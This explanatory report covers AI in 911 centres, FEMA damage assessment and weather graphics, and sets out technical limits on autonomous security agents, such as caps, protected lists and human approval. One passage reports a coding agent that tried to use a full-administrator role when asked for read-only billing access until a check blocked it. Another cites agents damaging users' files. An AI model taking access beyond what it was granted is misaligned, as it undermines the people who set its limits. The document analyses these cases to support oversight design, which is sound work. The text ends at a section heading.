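A 911 outage left more than 11 million people at risk for up to six hours, and more than 6,600 calls never reached a centre. The outage affected every county in Washington State. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, 5,618 of 6,410 call attempts (about 88%) failed. Apparently nobody died as a result of the outage.

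The first alarms sounded an hour after the counter stopped. The server labelled them "low level", a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted, and grouped several thousand of them into a summary. Staff did not realise that each one stood for a failed emergency call. Because of the label, the software also did not switch calls to Miami automatically. An unrelated 911 outage in Oregon that night further misled the engineers, who thought the two were connected. At about 6 a.m. they found the problem and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost at once.

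The failure looked like a quiet night to staff at the 911 centres. None of the affected centres in northern California noticed it, and officials there first heard of it from FCC investigators. Centres that did notice could not rely on the usual remedy of sending calls to a neighbouring centre, because that centre often depended on Englewood too.

TCS, a company that helped route Comcast's internet phone calls, detected the failure when it saw far fewer location lookups than 911 calls. A 911 centre normally looks up the caller's location once a call arrives. TCS told Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies sent Comcast's callers to a backup call centre more than three hours before Intrado switched hubs.

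Intrado later added a similar check, an alarm that sounds if the share of calls getting through drops over a 15-minute period, whatever the cause. If the 6,600 failures were spread evenly over six hours, about 275 calls failed every 15 minutes, which would probably have been enough to set off such an alarm by 12:10 a.m. Intrado also raised the counter's limit, began checking its value weekly and made calls switch hubs automatically when one hub cannot handle them. In settlements with the FCC, Intrado agreed to pay $1.4 million and CenturyLink, the telephone company that had hired it in Washington, agreed to pay $16 million.

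### What AI does in a call centre

AI can do several jobs in a 911 centre. Voice assistants can answer the non-emergency line, where people report noise or abandoned cars. Transcription software turns speech into text that a dispatcher can search during the call. Translation software helps a dispatcher start questioning a caller before an interpreter joins. Triage software estimates how urgent a call is or what is wrong with the patient.

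The main danger of using a voice assistant on a non-emergency line is that some callers have an emergency and the assistant may not recognise it. Suppose a centre's assistant answers 1,000 such calls a day, of which ten are emergencies. If it recognises 98% of the emergencies, it will miss one about every five days. If it also transfers 5% of the other calls to a person by mistake, staff will receive about 60 transfers a day, about ten of them emergencies. Most centres could handle that easily, so they could set the assistant to transfer calls on much weaker evidence and miss fewer emergencies.

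How the software connects to the call matters as much as its accuracy. If calls must pass through an AI service to reach a person, a crash in that service stops them, as the counter did in 2014. A service that only receives a copy of the audio can fail without blocking the call.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested a triage tool that listened to emergency calls and tried to recognise cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can teach the caller to give compressions. Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025).

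The Copenhagen tool used one model to transcribe the call and a second to estimate from the transcript whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. It updated its estimate every second and could display an alert on the dispatcher's screen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported a randomised trial of the tool that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the tool flagged a possible cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a computer randomly assigned the call either to the intervention group, where the dispatcher saw the alert, or to the control group, where the tool recorded the alert without displaying it.

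The researchers randomised 5,242 calls. They then excluded calls in which the national register showed no cardiac arrest, and others such as repeat calls and calls in which someone had already begun resuscitation. That left 654 calls. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

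Across all the calls it processed, the tool found more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

| Measure | Dispatchers | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

More than four in five alerts were false, mainly because only about one call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who had seen several false alerts had some reason to trust their own judgement over the next one. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the tool gave no reasons for its alerts. Displaying the words that triggered an alert, such as "he's turning blue", might have persuaded more dispatchers, but the trial did not test this. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that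 they should have given dispatchers more training.

The trial also left little room for improvement. It included only calls in which the tool had suspected a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of those, far more than their usual 77.5%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a range for the true effect from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit but not a smaller, useful one.

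If dispatchers in both groups had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra trips for each extra arrest recognised. Those trips may well be worthwhile on an ordinary day, since early chest compressions can save a life, but during a hurricane, when every ambulance is already out, they could delay help for people who are certainly in danger.

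The tool failed to process a quarter of the calls during the trial because its servers had too little capacity. Dispatchers could still answer those calls in the usual way. If the service had routed every call through the tool, the same lack of capacity could have blocked tens of thousands of calls.

More recent publications still rely on data from Copenhagen. The 2025 review finds "clear potential" in machine learning for dispatch and cites an analysis of 108,607 recorded calls from the city. Tests on recordings can measure how well a detector works, but not whether a dispatcher would act on its alerts. A centre that wants to buy a newer triage tool should ask for a trial in which dispatchers used it on live calls, and for the share of its alerts that were correct.

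### AI at FEMA

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, listed ten uses of AI at the agency in its January 2025 inventory, compared with 75 at Customs and Border Protection (DHS, 2025). The number may have changed, because the department has also compiled a separate inventory for 2025. The department's chief AI officer reviewed each use in that later inventory, according to the *Glossary* of an independent website about the inventories. The review matters because federal rules set extra duties for high-impact uses.

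One FEMA project used generative AI to help communities draft hazard mitigation plans, which describe how they will reduce the damage from future floods, fires or storms. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes it as one of three pilots in the Department of Homeland Security's AI roadmap. A mistake in a draft plan could lead a town to raise the wrong road, but officials have months to notice it.

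FEMA wants to know the full extent of the damage within 72 hours of a disaster, according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI use cases lists machine learning as part of these assessments, the Potomac Officers Club reported in *New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Join DHS Use Case Inventory*. In GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response*, FEMA officials said that aerial images taken before and after a hurricane help analysts find damage quickly. The agency uses the results to speed up emergency aid to survivors.

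The assessments depend on a map of the country's buildings that FEMA maintains with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the US Geological Survey. In early 2024, volunteers corrected building types on the map for one Louisiana parish, according to the USGS's *The National Map Corps*. The map covers only structures larger than 450 square feet, so an assessment based only on mapped buildings would not count the loss of a smaller trailer, even if a family lived in it.

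### How accurately software rates damage from the air

FEMA does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for its own assessments, but researchers at Texas A&M University have published one for a similar system. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes software that rates damage to buildings in photographs from small drones. Florida's response team used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could transmit or examine.

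The software uses the photographs and a map of building outlines. A model assigns every pixel to one of five damage classes, and a program adds up the pixels inside each outline to give the building a single rating. To train and test models, 130 people labelled 21,716 buildings in images from ten disasters. The researchers trained eight models on six of those disasters and tested them on the other four, which is a fair test because a real system also has to work on disasters that were not in its training data.

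They scored the models with macro F1. For each damage class, precision P is the share of buildings the model put in the class that belong there, and recall R is the share of buildings in the class that the model found. The score for the class is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the average over the five classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect model scores 1. The best model scored 0.511, and random guessing scored 0.175. A class would score about 0.51 if, for instance, 60% of the model's ratings in it were right and the model found 45% of the buildings that belonged there. Such a model can help decide which neighbourhood to visit first, but it is not good enough to decide whether a particular family gets money.

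The best model rated 415 buildings after the two hurricanes in about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. That time excludes sending the images to the researchers, who were elsewhere and had poor wireless connections to the disaster area. The researchers also inspected every result by hand before emergency managers received it. They have not yet measured whether the ratings led to faster or better decisions.

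Their biggest technical problem was that building outlines on the map did not line up with the photographs, so an outline might fall partly on a garden or the house next door. In the tests, using uncorrected outlines lowered the best model's score by only about 4%, from 0.511 to 0.492. During the hurricanes, misalignment cut performance by at least 39.1%, and staff had to move outlines by hand. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but an agency that relied on the test result would have badly underestimated the problem.

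Manzini and colleagues also trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies to use the system, and only one question was about how well the model performed. The trainees cared more about whether the results would fit the maps and files they already used. The researchers took this as a sign that the field needs measures closer to users' concerns, such as time to a decision. That is sensible, but the trainees' little interest in errors is worrying, because they will have to catch those errors themselves once the researchers stop checking every result.

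Damage ratings based on aerial photographs also sometimes disagree with what inspectors find on the ground. For example, water can ruin the inside of a house and leave its roof intact. Even a model that agreed perfectly with its human labellers would miss the damage they could not see in the photographs.

### A hypothetical mapping error

In this hypothetical case, a tornado destroys all 200 homes on Elm Street in a town of 2,000 homes and spares the rest. The town's building map is off by the width of one block, so the software rates the 200 homes on Elm Street as intact and 200 intact homes on Oak Street as destroyed. The total of 200 destroyed homes is correct, so an official who looks only at the total will not notice the error.

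The town has ten inspectors, who can each visit ten homes a day. They have orders to visit every home on Oak Street, which would take two days. But the first inspector would see the mistake within minutes and phone the office, so this part of the error would probably waste an hour or two.

Supply errors could last longer. If the town orders water for three people per home, at four litres each a day, a truck takes 2,400 litres to Oak Street every morning. The driver may assume that residents asked for it.

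Errors in aid payments could last the longest. Suppose a program pays $1,000 to every household whose home is rated "destroyed", without waiting for an inspection. It sends $200,000 to Oak Street, and officials later have to ask for it back. Families on Elm Street get a letter wrongly saying their homes have no damage, and they have to appeal, perhaps from a shelter and without their papers.

An analyst who compared 20 randomly chosen homes with the photographs would very probably prevent all of this. The error affects 400 of the 2,000 ratings, or 20%, so the chance that all 20 sampled ratings are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If only 40 ratings in the town were wrong, the same check would miss the error about two times in three. The analyst would then do better to check a few homes on each street, because mapping errors tend to affect neighbouring homes together.

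### What emergency managers want and what they can buy

FEMA has specialists who can make such checks, but many local agencies do not. More than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). The study, written for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations.

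Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns told Greenberg and Anderson what they found hardest. They most often named situational awareness, which means working out what is happening from many incomplete reports. One described "having to filter through a lot of white noise" to find what mattered. AI that summarises reports could help a one-person office a lot. But officials who need a summary because they are short of time will also have little time to check it against the reports, and an error could send the only fire engine to the wrong side of the county.

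Some officials already use language models for note-taking, translation and plans for specific incidents. Others, or their staff, use personal accounts without official approval and say they enter only public information. The 14 jurisdictions volunteered to discuss AI, so their answers don't measure how common this is nationally. An agency whose officials or staff use unapproved accounts has no record of which decisions relied on a model's answer, so if an answer turned out to be wrong, the agency could not easily find the other decisions it had affected.

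In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) identified 1,179 AI products that might be relevant to emergency management. About half were designed for it or had a documented use in it. Most handled only a narrow part of a task, so an agency would need several together. One in five needed another product to work at all.

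Products that a county uses together may also share a dependency. Most of the products Jensen and colleagues studied need technical integration, which requires steady data and a continuous internet connection. A hurricane that cuts the connection could disable them all at once, just when the county needs them.

Buyers also lack the information to compare products. Most companies do not publish prices, and few offer verifiable assurances about how they govern their AI. The RAND team suggests an independent clearing house that would evaluate products as *Consumer Reports* evaluates cars and washing machines. This would help small agencies most, because none could test even 1% of the market on its own.

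The Markle Foundation, a charity that wants to speed up responsible use of AI in this field, paid for both studies. That gives it some reason to stress the technology's promise, though the studies report the obstacles plainly. The foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) lists 40 possible uses from the workshops, including damage assessment and support for call centres. The foundation plans training, a practical guide, pilot projects, research, a summit and a standing alliance of agencies and companies. The pilots could be the most useful part if they measure errors as well as hours saved.

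### The Weather Service's map of invented towns

AI errors can get past trained staff, as happened at the National Weather Service on 3 January 2026. Its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media, with a map that included two towns that do not exist. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts for "Whata Bod", a little to the south (Mellen, 2026, *‘Whata Bod’*, Washington Post).

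The Weather Service said that a local office had used AI to create the base map, the layer under the forecast that shows places. Its spokeswoman said staff had "quickly corrected" the map, but the post stayed up until Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. In November 2025 the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini AI, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made that image.

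Image generators draw letters as shapes instead of looking up place names, so they can produce a convincing label for a town that does not exist. Staff can avoid this by drawing the map with ordinary mapping software, which takes names and positions from a database, and can still use AI for decoration. A reviewer who knew the area would have spotted "Whata Bod" at once, but one who checked only the wind speeds might have missed it.

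The mistake did little direct harm because the forecast was mild and residents knew the real names. A visitor who read a fire warning with an invented town name would have more trouble. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen that he did not think staff would use generative AI for a dangerous event, but the agency said that using AI in material for the public was uncommon but not prohibited.

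Gloninger also pointed out that a bad graphic is not evidence about the quality of the AI models that predict the weather. The agency's parent body, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had announced a set of these models a month earlier, and many experts welcomed them. The models learn from weather data, and forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather. Readers may not distinguish the graphics from the models, so a bad graphic could reduce their trust in good forecasts.

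Hundreds of Weather Service employees had left or lost their jobs in the previous year. The parent agency promised to fill many of the vacancies by September 2026. Nobody has shown that the losses caused the error in Missoula, though a short-staffed office has more reason to use software to draw its maps and fewer people to check them.

### Could FEMA do the work by hand?

Whether FEMA could manage without automated tools depends on how many of its employees have the right training, are free in the week they are needed and have practised the manual method recently, not on its total headcount.

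Suppose a hurricane hits an area with 100,000 buildings, FEMA wants damage ratings within 72 hours, and analysts work 12 hours a day. If an analyst needs two minutes to rate a building from photographs, the job takes about 3,300 hours and requires about 93 analysts. If software makes the first rating and an analyst spends 30 seconds checking each rating, the job takes about 830 hours and requires about 23 analysts.

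An agency could reasonably hire only 23 analysts. If the software then failed, they would need about 12 days to do the work by hand, which would delay help to families. As a fallback, the agency could keep a reserve of 70 trained people from states, universities or contractors, or accept a rougher manual method, such as rating whole blocks instead of single buildings. Either would work only if staff had rehearsed it.

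Overlapping disasters make the shortage worse. From 2020 to 2024, the United States averaged 23 weather and climate disasters a year that each cost at least a billion dollars, up from 6.7 a year in the 2000s, according to figures Greenberg and Anderson take from federal records. If each disaster occupied a response team for 30 days, about 1.9 teams would be busy on average. If the disasters arrived independently and evenly through the year, four or more would overlap about 12% of the time, and an agency with three teams would not have enough. The share is probably higher in late summer and autumn, when hurricanes and wildfires cluster.

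FEMA could measure its dependence on the software by switching it off during an exercise, giving the staff on duty photographs from a past hurricane, and timing how long they take to find the worst-hit streets.

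## Technical limits on automated actions

In a hypothetical agency, an AI agent protects 100,000 devices and may isolate a device from the network or disable a user's account without human approval. A bad update from its supplier causes the agent to flag a common office file as malware, much as McAfee's scanner flagged a Windows file in 2010. The agent isolates 2,000 devices a minute, so 40,000 are offline by the time staff notice 20 minutes later.

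Now suppose that ordinary code outside the agent allows only 50 isolations an hour unless a person approves more. After 20 minutes, at most 50 devices are offline. The agent makes the same error as before, but if a technician needs 15 minutes to check and reconnect each device, the repair takes 12.5 hours of work instead of 10,000.

Code that enforces a limit of 50 device isolations per hour has to count over any 60-minute period. If the count reset on the hour, an agent that went wrong at 9:50 could isolate 50 devices before 10:00 and another 50 just after.

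### Caps and protected lists

A cap of 50 device isolations an hour still allows 1,200 a day, so it only gives someone time to review what the agent is doing. An attacker can also exhaust the cap by planting obvious malware on 50 old laptops, which leaves the agent unable to isolate the server he is targeting that hour.

A cap on the number of commands can still allow widespread disruption, because one command may isolate a whole department or disable an account used by a program that 10,000 people rely on. The code that enforces the cap should therefore count the devices and people each command affects, which requires the agency to know which programs use which accounts.

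The 50 devices could also include some that do emergency work, such as dispatching ambulances or sending public alerts. If 500 of the agency's devices do such work and the agent's mistakes fall at random, 50 isolations have a 22% chance of hitting at least one of them. A protected list prevents this by allowing the agent to report a threat on those devices but not to isolate them. The list should also cover the servers those devices need, the administrators' own machines and the break-glass accounts.

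Lists of devices that the agent can't touch go out of date. A laptop at a command post that opened last night, for example, is probably not listed yet. Attackers who learn which devices are on the list also have good reason to target them first, so analysts need to watch those devices round the clock, which they can do for 500 devices but not for 100,000.

### Permissions the agent cannot change

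The agency's agent does not need to delete accounts, rewrite access policies or raise its own cap, so it should not have permission to do so. Agents may try to use more access than a job requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked its programming agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

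An agency can go further and give an AI system no power to act. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant, built by researchers who worked inside a security operations centre, that gathers evidence and drafts reports while analysts make every decision. Such an assistant could not isolate a device by mistake, but a device that really was infected would stay connected at least until an analyst had read the draft.

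Narrow permissions would not have stopped the bad update, because isolating devices was the agent's job. Such permissions also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent's tools in a sealed environment as safe but laborious, because engineers must configure each new capability.

An agent with two jobs needs only a short list of permitted commands, and ordinary code can enforce that list without having to infer what each command does. A second AI model could instead sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones, but it can misclassify them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that sorts software tools by their consequences. When a simulated rule forbade a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. The test deliberately included hard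 cases, so the usual rate may be lower.

### Testing the update and halting the agent

The agency could have caught the bad update before it reached the live agent by testing it on just one machine with the common file, because the fault affected every machine that had the file.

Rarer faults are much harder to find. If a fault hits one machine in 1,000, the chance that 300 test machines expose it is

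1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

For a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one in 1,000 devices, the agency would need about 3,000 test machines. Such a fault would affect only 100 of the agency's devices, which is tolerable if they are scattered office laptops but not if they are all dispatch consoles of the same model. Testing one machine of each kind may therefore be more useful than testing 300 chosen at random.

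A staged rollout also catches only faults that appear during the wait between stages. The defect in CrowdStrike's sensor, for example, went unnoticed for 142 days. If the agent's model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could change it for all 100,000 devices at once, so the agency needs a contract that lets it keep most devices on the old version while it tests the new one on a few.

An automatic stop condition takes effect after a fault has got past other safeguards. If the agent normally isolates about 20 devices a day, code that halts it after ten isolations in a minute would have stopped the bad update in about a third of a second. Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

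The agency has to decide in advance what happens to devices the agent has already isolated when it halts. If the code reconnected them all, an attacker could set off a burst of false alarms to get a rightly isolated machine reconnected. A stop condition based on speed also misses mistakes the agent makes slowly, and it can halt the agent in the middle of a real outbreak.

### Undoing mistakes and checking them

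Staff can release an isolated device or re-enable a disabled account, but they may not be able to recover everything associated with a deleted account. That is a good reason to let the agent disable accounts but leave deletion to people. The agency should test how fast it can reverse these actions, for instance by isolating 100 devices in a drill and timing their release. Reversing an action cannot undo some of the harm it has already caused, such as an ambulance leaving ten minutes late.

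The agency could also make every isolation lapse after four hours unless a person confirms it. That would undo mistaken isolations that people had forgotten about, but it would also reconnect infected machines that nobody had checked yet.

An independent check might have prevented the isolations altogether. Before the system acts on a file, ordinary code could look up how many devices have it and how long they have had it. A file that has been on 90,000 devices since spring is unlikely to be new malware. However, an attacker could tamper with the latest update to a common program, and a check that looked only at the program's name would wrongly treat the update as safe. A second AI detector could also serve as a check, though one from the same supplier might have received the same bad update.

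If all of this fails, the agency depends on fallbacks that its staff have practised. Checking 1,000 alarms a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the agency has six, they will get through 288 alarms, and they should have settled beforehand which ones come first. (Where AI controls physical equipment, the fallback is usually conventional automation.)

A second AI company may be a poor fallback. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026 and took two to three hours or more to recover. SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic, blamed the failure of xAI's Grok on an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to partners that use computing there. Some people speculated that when Anthropic's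 and xAI's services failed, their users switched to OpenAI's in large numbers.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Many of these limits end with a request for human approval. The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

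*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did their own kind of work. The mammography result doesn't fit that pattern, so an agency can't assume that its experts are immune to automation bias.

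*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the randomised trial closest to the hypothetical agency's situation. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing the company's own AI agent, which judges whether suspicious emails are malicious. In the trial, 167 security analysts received 25 emails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, including one false "malicious" and one false "harmless" verdict per analyst, and a control group worked without AI.

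False "harmless" verdicts clearly hurt analysts' performance. Of those who saw one, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of the control group. False "malicious" verdicts made little difference. Analysts accepted 54% of them, while the control group, working unaided, wrongly flagged 48% of the same kind of email, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono's conclusion that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts is fair, although they accepted more than half of the false ones.

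Suppose analysts at the agency also approve 54% of wrong isolation requests. If ten analysts each rule on one request a minute, about five devices a minute go offline by mistake instead of 2,000. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the analysts' slowness, which cuts the rate by a factor of 200. Their judgement cuts it roughly in half again. If the agency lets them approve requests in bulk to save time, only their judgement would still reduce the mistakes.

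### When approval becomes a formality

People also get worse at catching dangerous permission requests as they review more of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

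Anthropic sells the tool and was arguing for fewer approval requests, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. The company's announcement does not give the rate at which the automated check blocked harmless commands in the study. But these limitations do not easily explain the decline over a session.

By these counts, a tired reviewer also adds little to an automated check. The check blocked 937 commands and missed 116, of which the testers caught only six. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

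Rules written in advance could spare people approval requests, but only if the rules allow or forbid actions outright. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually let through 40.3% of those seven. Another group, who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, let through 60%.

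The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them for approval. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the gap between the groups may be smaller than it looks. The lesson for the agency is to set a "never" rule for the dispatch consoles before staff are under time pressure.

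### Requests that people can judge

People can't judge whether to approve an automated action if the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

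A useful request at the hypothetical agency would show the analyst that the agent is asking to isolate 1,950 more devices, that 12 of them are in dispatch, and that the reason is one file that has been on most devices since March. An analyst who saw only "isolate group 7, threat confirmed" would have little basis for deciding whether to approve it.

People catch problems more easily when the signs are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, but readily spotted the visible failures. The request should therefore include the results of independent checks.

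The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took more work. If an analyst can approve an automated action with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the agency will get more approvals than it should.

Training has a mixed record of protecting people from bad AI advice. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still reasoned worse than those who received sound ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. When identifying aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The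 paper suggests that military education helped. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against the public's 52%, so they may have needed the advice less.

Warnings about specific AI answers may help users more than general training does. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer based on three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't separate their effects.

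An essay from the Modern War Institute argues that human oversight can work where errors are visible, people can revisit decisions and delay does little harm, but weakens in a crisis. Most of these experiments fit that view, which suggests focusing people's attention on caps, protected lists and plans well before an emergency. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. They probably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them.

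### Restarting after an outage

An agent that loses its connection may be unable to determine which of its actions went through. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives the example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders a truckload of supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent repeats every unconfirmed action when service returns, it will order a second truckload.

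The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 prompted the article. The outage lasted about 24 hours and was unrelated to AI agents. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment and application services closed over the weekend while Microsoft was recovering, then reopened them one at a time after checks.

At the hypothetical agency, analysts approve disabling 400 accounts at 02:00, after passwords are stolen. The link between the agent and the identity system fails after 250 accounts have been disabled, but the agent's record lists all 400 as unconfirmed. During the night, staff phone the users, find that 100 of the disabled accounts are safe, and turn them back on. If the agent repeats its orders when the link returns at 05:00, it will lock those 100 users out again.

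Engineers can reduce this risk by giving every order a unique number and having the identity system ignore any order whose number it has already processed. Repeating the order is then harmless, a property called idempotence. This safeguard fails if the identity system discards old numbers before the outage ends, or if the agent mistakes a repeated order for a new task and gives it a new number.

It is safer to reconcile the records first. Software compares the agent's list with the identity system's log and the staff's notes, and finds 150 accounts that nobody has dealt with. Those accounts need a new decision, because the approval is three hours old and some of the users may have changed their passwords since. Meanwhile, the agent can read and draft, but it cannot disable accounts again until the three records match.

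Staff must also be able to stop the agent during the outage, so the override should not rely on the same sign-in service as the agent, as Eurasia Review points out. A switch that cuts the agent's access at the network level would still work.

### When attacks move faster than approval

The main objection to all these limits is that they slow correct defensive actions as well as mistaken ones. Attackers can now exploit a new weakness within hours, and once they are inside a network, their software can spread in minutes.

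Suppose malware in the agency's network doubles every five minutes, and the agent first recognises it on 64 devices. Without a cap, the agent isolates all 64 in two seconds. With a cap of 50, it leaves 14 connected, and those become 56 while an analyst takes ten minutes to decide. If nobody intervened for an hour, the 14 would become about 57,000. The stop condition of ten isolations a minute would have left even more infected devices connected.

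The objection holds for any fixed cap low enough to be safe on an ordinary day. A better design loosens the limit as the evidence gets stronger and as mistakes get easier to undo. The earlier rule for acting on an alarm accounts for both factors. If a wrongful isolation wastes two hours of work and a missed infection wastes 40, isolating a device is worthwhile when the chance of a real infection exceeds 2/42, or 4.8%.

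Suppose half of all sudden bursts of detections are real outbreaks and the rest come from bad updates, and that the suspect file is old and common in 90% of bad updates but only 2% of outbreaks. If the file is old and common, the chance of a real outbreak is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%, and the agent should wait. If the file is new or rare, the chance is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.10), or about 91%, and the agent should isolate at full speed.

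Reversibility changes the answer just as much. If one tested command can release a device within six minutes, a wrongful isolation wastes only 0.1 hours, and the threshold drops to 0.25%. Even the 2% case then justifies isolating an ordinary laptop. The rule treats each device separately, though, and 40,000 simultaneous isolations do more harm than 40,000 separate ones, because whole services stop. Some cap therefore still makes sense when the evidence is weak. The agency might set its hourly limits like this:

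| Evidence about the file | Each release needs a technician | One tested command releases every device |
|---|---|---|
| Old and common on the network | 50 | 500 |
| New to the network | 500 | 5,000 |
| New, and another supplier's detector agrees | 5,000 | No cap |

The protected list applies in every row, and the threshold for the stop condition would have to rise with the cap. Under these limits, the bad update could isolate at most 500 devices in an hour, and only if staff could release them quickly. The agent could still isolate all 64 infected devices at once if the malware was a new file.

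The figures in the table are illustrative, and there appears to be no public data on how many bursts of detections are real outbreaks. If only one in 100 were real, the chance of a real outbreak would fall from 91% to 9% for a new file, which is still high enough to act on. For an old file it would be about 0.02%, too low to justify isolation even with a quick release. The bottom row also depends on how often two suppliers' detectors make the same mistake, which is unclear.

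Attackers will also adapt. One who hides malware in an update to a common program benefits from the lowest cap. Another could forge the evidence required for the highest cap and cause the agent to take the agency offline. Forged evidence cannot raise a fixed cap. Nobody has shown how much of the extra speed an agency would have to give up to prevent this attack.

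## Federal rules and guidance

Few federal rules require the technical limits described above. Federal agencies must follow CISA's cybersecurity directives and White House rules on their own use of AI. Private operators must follow the rules of their sectors, such as reliability standards for the power grid, but regulators did not write those rules for AI agents. Most of what the government has published about agents in infrastructure is voluntary advice.

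### What agencies must do about high-impact AI

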